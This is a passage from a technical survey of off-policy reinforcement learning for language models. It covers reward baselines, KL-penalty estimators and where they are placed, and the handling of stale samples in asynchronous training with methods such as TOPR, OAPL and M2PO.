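They work out where training ends for a policy with a separate logit for every response. Write r̄ for the sampler's mean reward. If b is below r̄, the final policy is

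$$\pi(y)=\frac{\max\left(\mu(y)(r(y)-b)-\tau,\;0\right)}{\bar r-b}$$

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If b is no higher than the smallest reward, τ is zero. As b rises, τ rises too, and more responses drop to probability zero. Once b reaches r̄, usually only one response survives, the one with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − b). Above r̄, the survivor can also depend on the starting policy.

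With only two responses, training with baseline r̄ always leaves the better one, which makes high baselines look better than they are. Suppose instead that the sampler produces three responses, with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, in 10%, 60% and 30% of cases. The mean reward r̄ is 0.64. With b = r̄, μ(y)(r(y) − b) is 0.036, 0.156 and −0.192, so training ends with the policy producing only the second-best response. Refreshing the sampler can't bring back the best response, because the policy no longer produces it. With b = 0, the policy gives the best response 16% of the time and the second-best 84%, and every refresh multiplies the odds of the best over the second-best by 1/0.9.

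Arnal and colleagues prove that every refresh raises the expected reward if b is below r̄, but that repeated refreshing reaches the maximum only if b is also below a threshold. Here the threshold is 0.4, well below r̄. Very low baselines are safe, but they slow learning. The best response catches up with the second-best after about 17 refreshes at b = 0 and about 35 at b = −1.

A simulation with 100 options and random rewards between 0 and 1 behaved as the theorem predicts. The final policy kept many options when the baseline was below the sampler's mean reward of 0.54, and exactly one when the baseline was at or above it. Arnal and colleagues then refreshed the sampler 40 times, with 500 updates in each round. Runs with baselines at or above the mean stayed with the option they first chose, and baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to a worse final policy than baselines of 0.5 or less.

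For language models, a fixed baseline would be above the mean reward on hard prompts and below it on easy ones. Arnal and colleagues therefore used the mean reward of eight responses to each prompt plus a constant shift. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B on mathematical problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They copied the policy to the sampler only once every 250 updates, so at 128 responses per update, one checkpoint supplied 32,000 training responses.

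Training accuracy improved as the shift approached zero from below, and test accuracy improved less. Both collapsed at shifts of zero or above, and sooner at larger shifts. With Llama 8B, all seven runs with a shift of zero collapsed, though only near the end of training. A shift of −0.1 kept training stable for runs of this length, though under the bounded-loss argument the baseline would need to be much lower, because a shift of −0.1 still gives most wrong answers a negative weight.

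The shift has a drawback on the hardest prompts. If four of eight answers are correct, the weights are 1.1 for correct answers and −0.9 for wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, each has a weight of +0.1, so training teaches the model to imitate its wrong answers.

Arnal and colleagues also report faster learning and higher final accuracy with AsymRE than with GRPO, though they want further tests before drawing firm conclusions. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) provides an outside comparison, in which AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4%. AsymRE scored higher on four of them, including MATH500 (79.2% to 70.2%), but lower on the three drawn from the AMC and AIME competitions.

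### Tapered off-policy REINFORCE

Le Roux and colleagues keep the negative weights and reduce them as the policy abandons the bad responses. Their method, TOPR, has the expected update

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[w(y)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right],\qquad w(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r\ge 0\\ \min\left(\pi(y|x)/\mu(y|x),\,1\right) & \text{if } r<0\end{cases}$$

With a baseline, r − b replaces r. For a badly rewarded response, the capped importance weight shrinks the update as the policy makes that response less likely, as fresh sampling would. In the two-response example with b = 0.6, this reduces the update at p = 0.99 from 0.09 to 0.0014. Well-rewarded responses keep their full weight even if the policy rarely gives them, so the policy can learn them quickly. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper bound, and that it would have none if badly rewarded responses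 kept any fixed minimum weight.

The main experiment trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The starting model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems. Each method then trained the model for one pass over this fixed dataset, with rewards of 1 and −1, no baseline and no KL penalty. The data became more off-policy as the policy moved away from its starting point.

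Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions lacked the phrase that should introduce the final answer, so the grading program could not read them. PPO stopped improving early. It ignores a response once the response's probability has moved more than 20% in the direction the reward favours, and most of the data soon passed that limit. DPO, trained on up to 16 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions per problem, did better than either but remained well short of TOPR. Only TOPR, of the four methods, substantially reduced the number of unreadable solutions.

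Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but gave clearly lower accuracy than TOPR. With rewards of 1 and −1, both objectives have the same optimum, which is the policy that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the sampler. Since the wrong answers don't change this optimum, they must help a real network get closer to it in one pass, or help it generalise to new problems.

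Applying full importance weights to all responses worked as well as TOPR in the standard setting, but the gradients grew steadily. This growth did no visible harm there because the software capped the size of each gradient and only about a third of the solutions were wrong. When Le Roux and colleagues raised the cap a hundredfold and increased the share of wrong answers in the data to 60%, 31% of the fully weighted method's solutions were defective, compared with 12% of the starting model's. TOPR still improved on the starting model.

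These solutions had at most 512 tokens. On much longer responses, a small change in the policy can bring the ratio π/μ for a whole response close to zero. TOPR would then ignore most wrong answers and train almost entirely on correct ones.

Le Roux and colleagues also varied the baseline b, and their result at first appears to contradict AsymRE. If a fraction q of the data is correct, the correct answers have a total weight of q(1 − b) and the wrong ones (1 − q)(1 + b), before tapering. The two totals are equal when b is the mean reward. Accuracy was highest when correct answers had only 10–20% of the total weight, both in a dataset with 10% correct answers and in one with 50%. In the second dataset, this corresponds to a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, far above the mean reward of 0.

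The likely reason is TOPR's taper, which limits the damage each wrong answer can do, so TOPR can learn more from wrong answers. AsymRE has no importance weights, so a baseline below the mean is its only protection against negative weights. Neither result gives a best baseline for policy-gradient training in general.

Wrong answers also helped when training ran in several rounds. With a fresh dataset in each round, keeping only one correct solution per problem and filling the rest with wrong ones raised GSM8K accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. On the harder MATH problems, this worked less well in early rounds, when correct solutions were scarce.

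### Which updates leave the optimum in place

Cao and colleagues study a class of updates that includes AGRO, AsymRE and TOPR:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\omega(y)\,(R(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right]$$

R is the plain reward or, with a KL penalty, the regularised reward. The weight ω can be any function of the whole response and the policy, and b any function of the prompt and the policy. Their theorem gives conditions that must hold if the best policy, π\*, is a resting point:

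- Without a KL penalty, ω must be proportional to the whole-response importance weight π\*(y|x)/μ(y|x), except on responses whose reward equals the baseline.
- With a KL penalty, either ω must be proportional to that importance weight, or b must equal β log Z(x), which Cao and colleagues call the optimal soft value.

Let M(y) = μ(y|x)·ω(y)·(R(y) − b) be the total push that response y contributes. If every response has its own logit, the update to the logit of y is M(y) minus π\*(y|x) times the sum of M over all responses. This update is zero for every y only if M is proportional to π\*. Cao and colleagues derive the same condition token by token.

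With a KL penalty, all responses have the regularised reward β log Z at the optimum, so R − b is the same for all of them. If R − b is zero, every push vanishes and the weights can be anything. Otherwise, μω must be proportional to π\*, which makes ω an importance weight. Without the penalty, π\* never produces an inferior response, so any inferior response in the data must have either zero weight or a reward equal to b. The baseline of 0.5 in the two-response example meets this condition because B is the only inferior response and its reward is 0.5. No single baseline can equal the rewards of two inferior responses if those rewards differ.

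These conditions are necessary. With a KL penalty, an update that violates them will move a policy away from the optimum π\* even if it starts there. The Kimi loss does this because its baseline is the mean plain reward.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that training will reach π\*. Reversing the sign of AGRO's update, for example, keeps π\* as a fixed point but makes every step lead away from it. Whole-response importance weights do lead training toward π\* because they reproduce the on-policy gradient. The mean regularised reward also does so when used as the baseline, because it turns the update into the gradient of AGRO's loss, which has its minimum at π\*.

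Training can approach the best policy even when an update violates the theorem's conditions. Without a KL penalty, the optimum lies at the edge of the possible policies, where some probabilities are zero. In the two-response example, a baseline of 0.6 violates the conditions because the update at p = 1 is 0.09 instead of zero, but that update points towards p = 1, and training does approach the best policy. The theorem also doesn't cover updates that weight each token by its own ratio, which many production systems use.

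The KL penalty approach works because the regularised reward at the optimum is the same for every response, which requires that the model's tokens alone determine what happens next. If the model calls a tool whose output is partly random, this equality holds only on average over the tool's outputs, so the optimum is generally not a resting point, even with the right baseline.

### Pessimism about responses the sampler never writes

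Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times the average score to the update. This added term equals δ times the update from supervised fine-tuning on all of the sampler's responses, good and bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) similarly describes AsymRE as REINFORCE plus a term that imitates an older version of the policy.

The Kimi loss also contains this kind of shift. Its baseline is lower than the mean regularised reward by τ times the forward KL divergence from the round's starting policy to the current one, so the shift is zero at the start of a round and grows as the policy moves away from where it started.

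Imitation helps when coverage is poor. AGRO's loss alone puts no limit on the probability of a third response, C, that the sampler never writes. With a shift of δ, each update lowers C's logit in proportion to δ times C's probability, pushing that probability toward zero. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy has to learn from a fixed dataset, call this pessimism, because the learner treats anything the data do not cover as bad. Pessimism protects against responses that only seem good, but it also gives up good responses that are missing from the data.

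Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimising the loss of a version of AsymRE with a KL penalty is equivalent to a two-player game. One player chooses a policy, and the other chooses the reward function that makes this policy look worst while still fitting the data. A policy that relies on responses outside the data does badly in this game, because the second player is free to give those responses low rewards.

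The shift also reduces how much the data must cover for a guarantee to hold. Without the shift, the bound on the policy's shortfall from the optimum depends on the worst mismatch between the data and any policy that training might consider. The shifted objective yields a policy that does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, and the bound depends only on the data's mismatch with that one policy. Both bounds shrink as one over the square root of the number of prompts.

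Pessimism moves AGRO's resting point, from p = 0.731 to 0.714 for a shift of 0.1 in the original two-response example (rewards of 1 and 0, β = 1, m = 0.5). Cao and colleagues keep this error small in their proof by reducing the shift as the dataset grows. For 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, their formula gives a shift of about 0.004, far below the 0.1 that worked for Arnal and colleagues, who also trained without a KL penalty. The theory therefore supports lowering the baseline but does not explain why a shift as large as 0.1 worked.

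## The KL penalty in the reward and in the loss

Most systems that penalise distance from the reference model estimate the KL divergence from the sampled text. Programmers can choose between several formulas for the estimate, and can either subtract it from the reward or add it to the loss and let the software differentiate it. On fresh samples from the policy, some combinations give the intended penalty and others give a different penalty or none. On samples from elsewhere, the simplest formula can push the policy away from the reference model.

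### Three estimates and two places

Write L for the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) of a response. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimates of the reverse KL from a single sample, now known as k1, k2 and k3:

$$k_1=L,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12L^2,\qquad k_3=L+e^{-L}-1$$

On the policy's own samples, k1 and k3 equal the reverse KL on average, and k2 comes close. But k1 is noisy because it is negative for any response that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model, while k2 and k3 are never negative. In Schulman's test on two normal distributions with a true divergence of 0.005, k1 had a standard deviation of 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Schulman's post is about measuring the divergence and does not discuss differentiating the estimates.

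The program can put an estimate in the reward by subtracting β times its value, without differentiating it. The adjusted reward then multiplies the score as usual. The program can instead add β times the estimate to the loss and differentiate it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that early training on human feedback used k1 in the reward, and that GRPO later popularised k3 in the loss.

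### Gradients on fresh samples

For any estimate k that depends on the policy, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, start from the identity

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[k\,\nabla\log\pi\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla k\right]$$

An estimate in the reward contributes only the term with k∇log π, and an estimate in the loss contributes only the term with ∇k. Since ∇L = ∇log π, the gradients in the loss are

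$$\nabla k_1=\nabla\log\pi,\qquad\nabla k_2=L\,\nabla\log\pi,\qquad\nabla k_3=\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}\right)\nabla\log\pi$$

The gradient of k1 in the loss averages to zero, so k1 in the reward gives the whole reverse-KL gradient, which is the average of L times the score. The gradient of k2 in the loss is also L times the score.

When k3 is in the loss, the factor π_ref/π turns the average over the policy into an average over the reference model, which gives the forward-KL gradient. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental. The gradient comes entirely from the term e^(−L) − 1, which is in k3 only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would double the average gradient without changing the average of the estimate.

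With a reward added, k3 in the loss leads to the policy βπ_ref/(c − r), where c makes the probabilities sum to one. In the two-response example, this gives p = 0.707 instead of 0.731. The difference can be larger when β is small, because the forward KL rises steeply as the policy's probability for anything the reference model writes approaches zero. In the earlier example, where the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the forward KL solves it 91% of the time instead of 99.96%.

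Putting k3 in the reward gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. At p = 0.8 in the example, that is 0.22 − 0.30 = −0.08, so the penalty moves the policy further from the reference model. This is because k3 is positive whether the policy gives a response more often or less often than the reference model does. Response B, which the policy now gives too rarely, has a k3 of 0.58, compared with 0.095 for A, so subtracting k3 from the reward makes B even rarer. Subtracting k1 instead raises B's reward, because B's k1 is −0.92, and this moves the policy back toward the reference model.

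### Gradients on samples from elsewhere

When the samples come from a sampler other than the policy, gradient descent on k1 in the loss subtracts the average score. This moves the policy away from the sampler, and the reference model has no influence. Adding β times k1 to the loss is the same as raising the baseline by β, so it carries the same dangers as a high baseline off-policy.

The table shows the example when the sampler and the reference model both give each response half the time. The gradients are for the penalty alone at p = 0.8, and a positive gradient pulls the model back towards the reference model. The final values of p come from training with the reward and β = 1, starting from the reference model and using the group mean as the baseline.

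| Penalty | Gradient, fresh samples | Gradient, 50/50 sampler | Final p, fresh samples | Final p, 50/50 sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.731 | 0.714 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.707 | 0.688 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | −0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.08 | −0.12 | 1 | 1 |

The rows for k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss differ off-policy only because of the baseline. A penalty in the reward also enters the group mean, which makes the update the same as AGRO's and keeps the optimum in place. A penalty in the loss leaves the baseline at the mean plain reward, as in the Kimi loss, and the minimum shifts in the same way. (This assumes that the program recomputes L as the policy changes and doesn't weight the samples.)

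The estimates also stop measuring the divergence. At p = 0.8, the reverse KL is 0.19 and the forward KL is 0.22, but over the 50/50 samples k3 averages 0.34 and k1 averages −0.22, even though a KL divergence can't be negative. According to the documentation in PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 no longer estimates either the reverse or the forward KL on tokens from another source.

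Using k3 in the loss causes a further problem when samples are stale. If the policy has cut a token's probability to a hundredth of the reference model's, the gradient of k3 is −99 times the gradient of the token's log-probability, compared with −4.6 times for k2. The current policy rarely samples such a token, but an older checkpoint may have sampled it often.

### The importance-weighted term

GRPO draws its tokens from an older policy, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its k3 term omits the importance weight needed to correct for this. They multiply each token's k3 by that weight, w. DeepSeek later used the weighted term to train DeepSeek-V3.2.

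The weight's effect depends on whether the software differentiates it, a distinction explained in *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026). If the software treats w as a constant, the weight corrects for the sampler, but the average gradient is still that of the forward KL, 0.30 in the example at p = 0.8. Differentiating w as well adds the missing k∇log π term and gives the reverse-KL gradient, 0.22. Differentiating w changes the update even on fresh samples, where w equals 1 but its gradient isn't zero. DeepSeek's formula gives the intended unbiased gradient only if the software differentiates w.

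There is little direct evidence of how much the correction improves a trained model. Zhang and colleagues' method beat DAPO, a variant of GRPO, by up to six percentage points on AIME competition problems. But it also capped the importance weights differently and updated the reference model at intervals, so the KL term may account for little of the gain.

### Tokens and whole responses

One can apply these formulas to a whole response or to each token separately. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, ℓ_t. On fresh samples, the gradient of the whole-response reverse KL is

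$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\ell_s\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t)\right]$$

where π(y_t) is the probability of token t given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Token-level k2 in the loss replaces the inner sum with ℓ_t alone. It therefore ignores the effect of a token on how far the policy diverges later.

Suppose the policy and the reference model both begin a response with X or Y, each with probability 1/2. After Y their predictions are identical, and after X their divergence is 1. The token-level penalty has no gradient on the choice between X and Y, but the whole-response penalty has a gradient of 0.25 with respect to the log-odds of X, so minimizing it makes the policy more likely to choose Y.

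Token-level k2 in the loss thus gives an unbiased gradient for the divergence at each token but a biased one for the divergence of the whole response. Half the square of the summed log-ratio gives an unbiased gradient for the whole response, as does k1 in the reward if the summed log-ratio multiplies every token's score. According to Tang and Munos, token-level k3 in the loss does not give the gradient of any whole-response divergence, because the policy generates the preceding text while the reference model's probabilities weight the next token. The importance-weighted term has the same token-level limitation, and its weight doesn't correct for preceding text that an older policy generated.

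Tang and Munos tested how much this matters when the policy is far from its target. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match a 70-billion-parameter one on MATH prompts, with no reward. Token-level training with the correct gradient reduced the divergence, while training with k3 in the loss reduced it only a little. The whole-response gradient worked better than either, and methods that reduce its noise improved the results further.

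The 8B model trained for reward with β = 0.001 stayed close to the reference model. In that setting, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward at a given divergence, as expected, because forward and reverse KL are nearly equal for similar distributions. Adding k1 to the loss gave the least reward at a given divergence at every value of β.

Applying k3 to whole responses risks numerical problems that the token-level version mostly avoids. If a response has 256 tokens and the policy has lowered each token's log-probability by 0.05, the ratio π_ref/π is about 360,000 for the whole response but 1.05 for each token. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with diffusion language models in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*. These models fill in masked tokens in several passes and have no simple left-to-right token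 probabilities, so the researchers had to estimate the log-probability of the whole response. On Sudoku puzzles with the penalty in the loss, the reward stayed low throughout with k3, improved somewhat before collapsing with k1, and rose steadily to the highest level with k2.

### The experiments of A Comedy of Estimators

Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3, but not k2, both in the reward and in the loss. In their main on-policy experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They sampled five responses per prompt, used the mean reward of the other four as the baseline for each, and tried β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

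With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at every value except 0.1 for Llama. Shah and colleagues suggest that the zero-average term adds harmful noise. This noise can be large, because the term is equivalent to a higher baseline. At β = 1, the weight on a response lies between −2 and 0, so an update never directly reinforces a correct answer and can only make it more likely by pushing wrong answers down harder.

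Training was stable both with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues tested the trained models on further mathematics problems and, outside the training domain, on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Qwen and Llama both did better with k1 in the reward. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement over k3 in the loss was 6.2% in mathematics and 19.1% in the sciences. For Llama, it was 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in the sciences, so the results don't show that the correct gradient helps most outside the training domain.

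It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the direction of the gradient. The two methods can give penalties of different strength at the same β, and a larger β made the models worse with either method. k1 in the reward may therefore do better partly because it constrains the policy less. Qwen also did better with k3 in both the reward and the loss than with k3 in the loss alone. This supports the gradient identity, because the two contributions of k3 add up to the reverse-KL gradient, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from penalty strength.

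None of the four combinations gives the correct whole-response gradient off-policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (the number of updates the sampler may lag behind the policy). With β = 0.005, training was again stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. It was unstable with k3 in the reward, with k1 in the loss, and without any penalty. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same result on MATH at level 10, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every test. The two unstable combinations are the ones that drive p to 1 in the table.

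The KL penalty seems more useful with stale samples than with fresh ones. When Shah and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model on-policy to predict the inputs and outputs of code, it did best with no penalty.

### Evidence for token-level penalties

Zhang and Ba reach the opposite conclusion about placement. They argue that in long reasoning, a whole-response penalty penalizes each token for divergence that occurs thousands of tokens later, and they recommend a token-level penalty in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine and averaged its accuracy over seven datasets. WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty, reached 10.6%, and ordinary GRPO reached 31.2%. GRPO with a token-level penalty towards a moving average of the policy's own past parameters reached 34.8%.

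They also found that the forward KL can work better than the reverse KL. Computing the divergence exactly over the 32 most likely tokens and estimating the rest raised accuracy to 42.3% with the forward KL and 36.4% with the reverse KL. The reverse KL reached 42.5% when they added a term that moves probability to less likely tokens, so the forward KL probably did better because it kept the policy's choices varied. These results suggest that the whole-response reverse KL may not be the best objective for long tasks, even when its gradient is correct.

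Another reason for the disagreement may be how systems scale rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division distorts the objective if the reward includes the penalty. The effect is extreme when all answers to a prompt are correct, because their rewards then differ only in the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, so even a tiny penalty produces a full-sized update.

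Yao and colleagues report that GRPO collapsed when the penalty was in the reward. Shah and colleagues' main experiments used methods that skip the division, which may be why k1 in the reward worked for them. Yao and colleagues avoid the collapse by scaling the plain reward first and then subtracting, for each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. This keeps the whole-response gradient of the penalty without affecting how the reward is scaled. In their main large-model experiment on mathematics, the model trained this way solved more problems within 16 attempts than those trained with token-level penalties in the loss.

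## Stale samples in asynchronous reinforcement learning

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, one copy of the model (the sampler) writes responses while the trainer updates another (the policy), so most training text comes from an older checkpoint. Several losses have the same gradient just after the two copies synchronise, if both assign the same probabilities. The gradients diverge as the policy moves away from the sampler. At the same distance from the sampler, REINFORCE keeps pushing the policy further away, the clipped loss of PPO and GRPO stops pushing, and a squared loss pulls the policy back. Most experiments on this kind of training measure accuracy in mathematics or code, and a few also measure how varied the model's answers remain.

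### Why large runs use stale samples

*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating responses takes 50–80% of training time. Much of this time is spent waiting, because responses differ greatly in length. At one point in the experiments, the longest response had 30,720 tokens and the average response had 3,536. If the trainer waits for the longest response, the hardware slot that generated an average one is idle for 88.5% of the time. Discarding unfinished responses would avoid the wait but would also remove many answers to hard problems.

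DORA, a system from the Chinese company Meituan, starts each update as soon as enough responses have arrived. Unfinished responses continue under the checkpoint that started them and join a later batch. Each response therefore comes from a single checkpoint, whereas K2-Horizon's system can switch checkpoints in the middle of a response. On 128 GPUs, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training.

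The mismatch between inference and training software adds to the effect of lag. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, split the log-ratio of each token into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}=\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_s(y_t)}+\log\frac{\pi_s(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}$$

Here π_s(y_t) is the probability that the training software computes with the sampler's parameters. The first part comes from lag and is zero just after synchronisation. The second comes from the software, because low-level routines and numerical precision differ between inference and training. Mixture-of-experts models add another source of mismatch. They send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which sudden increases in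 this mismatch contributed to the collapse of GRPO.

### Four losses for a stale response

Write A for a response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation), and ρ_t = π(y_t)/μ(y_t) for the ratio of a token's probabilities. REINFORCE moves the parameters along A∇log π(y_t) and takes no account of the sampler. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) multiplies this by a capped ratio, which the software treats as a constant:

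$$\min(\rho_t,C)\,A\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t)$$

A common cap is C = 2. PPO and GRPO instead maximise

$$\min\left(\rho_tA,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint, and ε is usually 0.2. The gradient is ρ_tA∇log π(y_t) until the token's probability has moved more than 20% in the direction that the advantage favours, and zero after that.

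Ritter and colleagues use a squared loss in their method, Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy (OAPL). For G responses to a prompt, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{\mu(y_i|x)}-\left(r_i-\hat V\right)\right)^2,\qquad \hat V=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}e^{\,r_j/\beta}$$

This loss belongs to the same family as the AGRO and Kimi losses, but V̂ estimates β log Z from the group. If the estimate is exact, the loss has its minimum at the regularised optimum with the sampler as the reference model. The sampler receives new parameters only at long intervals, and each time it does, the trainer discards the old data.

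### The first update and the later ones

Immediately after synchronisation, every ratio ρ_t is 1 if the sampling and training software compute the same token probabilities. The cap and the clip then have no effect, so REINFORCE, TIS and the clipped loss give the same gradient on every sample. The gradient's scale can still differ if programs average over tokens differently.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives the REINFORCE update as the first gradient step on a squared loss over pairs of responses, like REBEL's, with the current policy as the reference. The derivation holds regardless of where the responses came from, but it doesn't guarantee that training reaches the best policy, because REINFORCE takes only one step on each loss before changing the reference.

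OAPL's first step is different because of its baseline. With all log-ratios at zero, gradient descent moves the parameters along 2β(r − V̂)∇log π(y), which is REINFORCE with V̂ in place of the mean reward. A constant baseline wouldn't change the expected direction, since ∇log π(y) averages to zero. But V̂ is computed from the group's rewards, including the response's own, so it is not independent of ∇log π(y).

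On the earlier problem, which the policy solves 10% of the time, with β = 0.1 and groups of eight, the expected first update to the log-odds of a correct answer (omitting the factor 2β) is 0.090 with the exact constant, 0.079 with the group mean and 0.053 with V̂. The direction is the same here, but the weights on individual responses differ greatly. If one answer in eight is correct, the group mean gives it a weight of 0.875 and each wrong answer −0.125. With V̂, the weights are 0.21 and −0.79, so wrong answers account for nearly all of the total weight, in absolute value.

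The two-response example shows what happens after the first step. Suppose the sampler picks A half the time, the baseline is the mean reward of 0.5, and there is no penalty for diverging from a separate reference model. OAPL uses β = 1 and the exact constant. The table gives the expected update to z as the policy's probability p of giving A rises, omitting OAPL's factor of 2.

| Loss | p = 0.5 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
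|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TIS, cap 2 | 0.25 | 0.248 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Clipped ratio, ε = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.248 | 0 | 0 |
| OAPL | 0.25 | 0.206 | 0.045 | −0.456 |

TIS reduces the update exactly as fresh sampling would, because the cap is never reached. The clipped loss stops the update at p = 0.6. OAPL settles at p = 0.731 and moves the policy back if it goes further. Ritter and colleagues point out that clipping can't move the policy back. The first update after synchronisation is unclipped, so one large step can take the policy far from the sampler, and the clip then only blocks further movement. Yang and colleagues add that clipping checks only the token the sampler chose, so it doesn't limit how much the probabilities of the other tokens change.

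### GRPO under long delays

In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) trained six models on mathematics with responses at least 256 updates old. They stored each batch of responses and used it once, after the delay. Until the first delayed batch was due, they trained on the base model's responses. The table gives average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh samples | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
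|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

The delay lowered GRPO's accuracy by 2.6 to 10.6 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues removed the clip to test whether it or the old data was responsible. Accuracy then rose well above that of clipped GRPO, sometimes to the level reached with fresh samples, before training collapsed. The old responses therefore still contained useful information that clipping had prevented the model from learning.

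An analysis of 90 million training tokens suggests why. The tokens whose ratios were furthest from 1 tended to occur where the model's next-token predictions were most uncertain. Frequently clipped tokens included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which often begin a reasoning step. Clipping affected only 1.22% of tokens in the 32B model's delayed run, but these were disproportionately at points where a solution can take a different course.

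M2PO, the method in the last column, removes far fewer tokens. Among the tokens that a clip could affect, it drops those with the largest squared log-ratios until the average squared log-ratio of the rest is below 0.04. This removed 0.06% of tokens in the 32B run. For every model, M2PO scored at most half a point below GRPO trained on fresh samples. However, Zheng and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on the same eight benchmarks, which favours all the methods and can hide a late decline.

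*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also reports strong early learning after widening the range of allowed ratios from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5. It attributes the later collapse to tokens with negative advantages that the current policy would rarely generate, and especially to the text that follows them. This is plausibly because token-level ratios don't account for the probability of the preceding text. After an unlikely token, the continuation may be likely under the current policy, so the continuation keeps nearly its full negative weight even though the policy would rarely reach it.

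At shorter delays, clipping matters more than importance weighting. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* reports GSM8K experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and samplers that received new parameters about every 16 steps. Removing the importance ratio but keeping the clip made almost no difference to performance, while removing both caused a collapse. Widening the clip range to 0.4–3 sped up learning without making training unstable, except when all the data came from the initial model.

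### Probe the Harness

A program may not compute the loss named in its configuration file. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) found four set-up errors in a comparison of methods for stale data, and correcting them changed the comparison's outcome.

In the main experiments, Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K for 100 updates, with 16 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt. The sampler received new parameters every 64 or 96 updates. With an interval of 96, the initial model wrote all the responses for the first 96 of the 100 updates. Pan was testing SAN, a method that needs no probabilities from the sampler. It reduces the weight of any token that is more surprising to the policy than the average token in the same response. SAN and its two variants at first appeared to beat both TIS and a clipped PPO loss.

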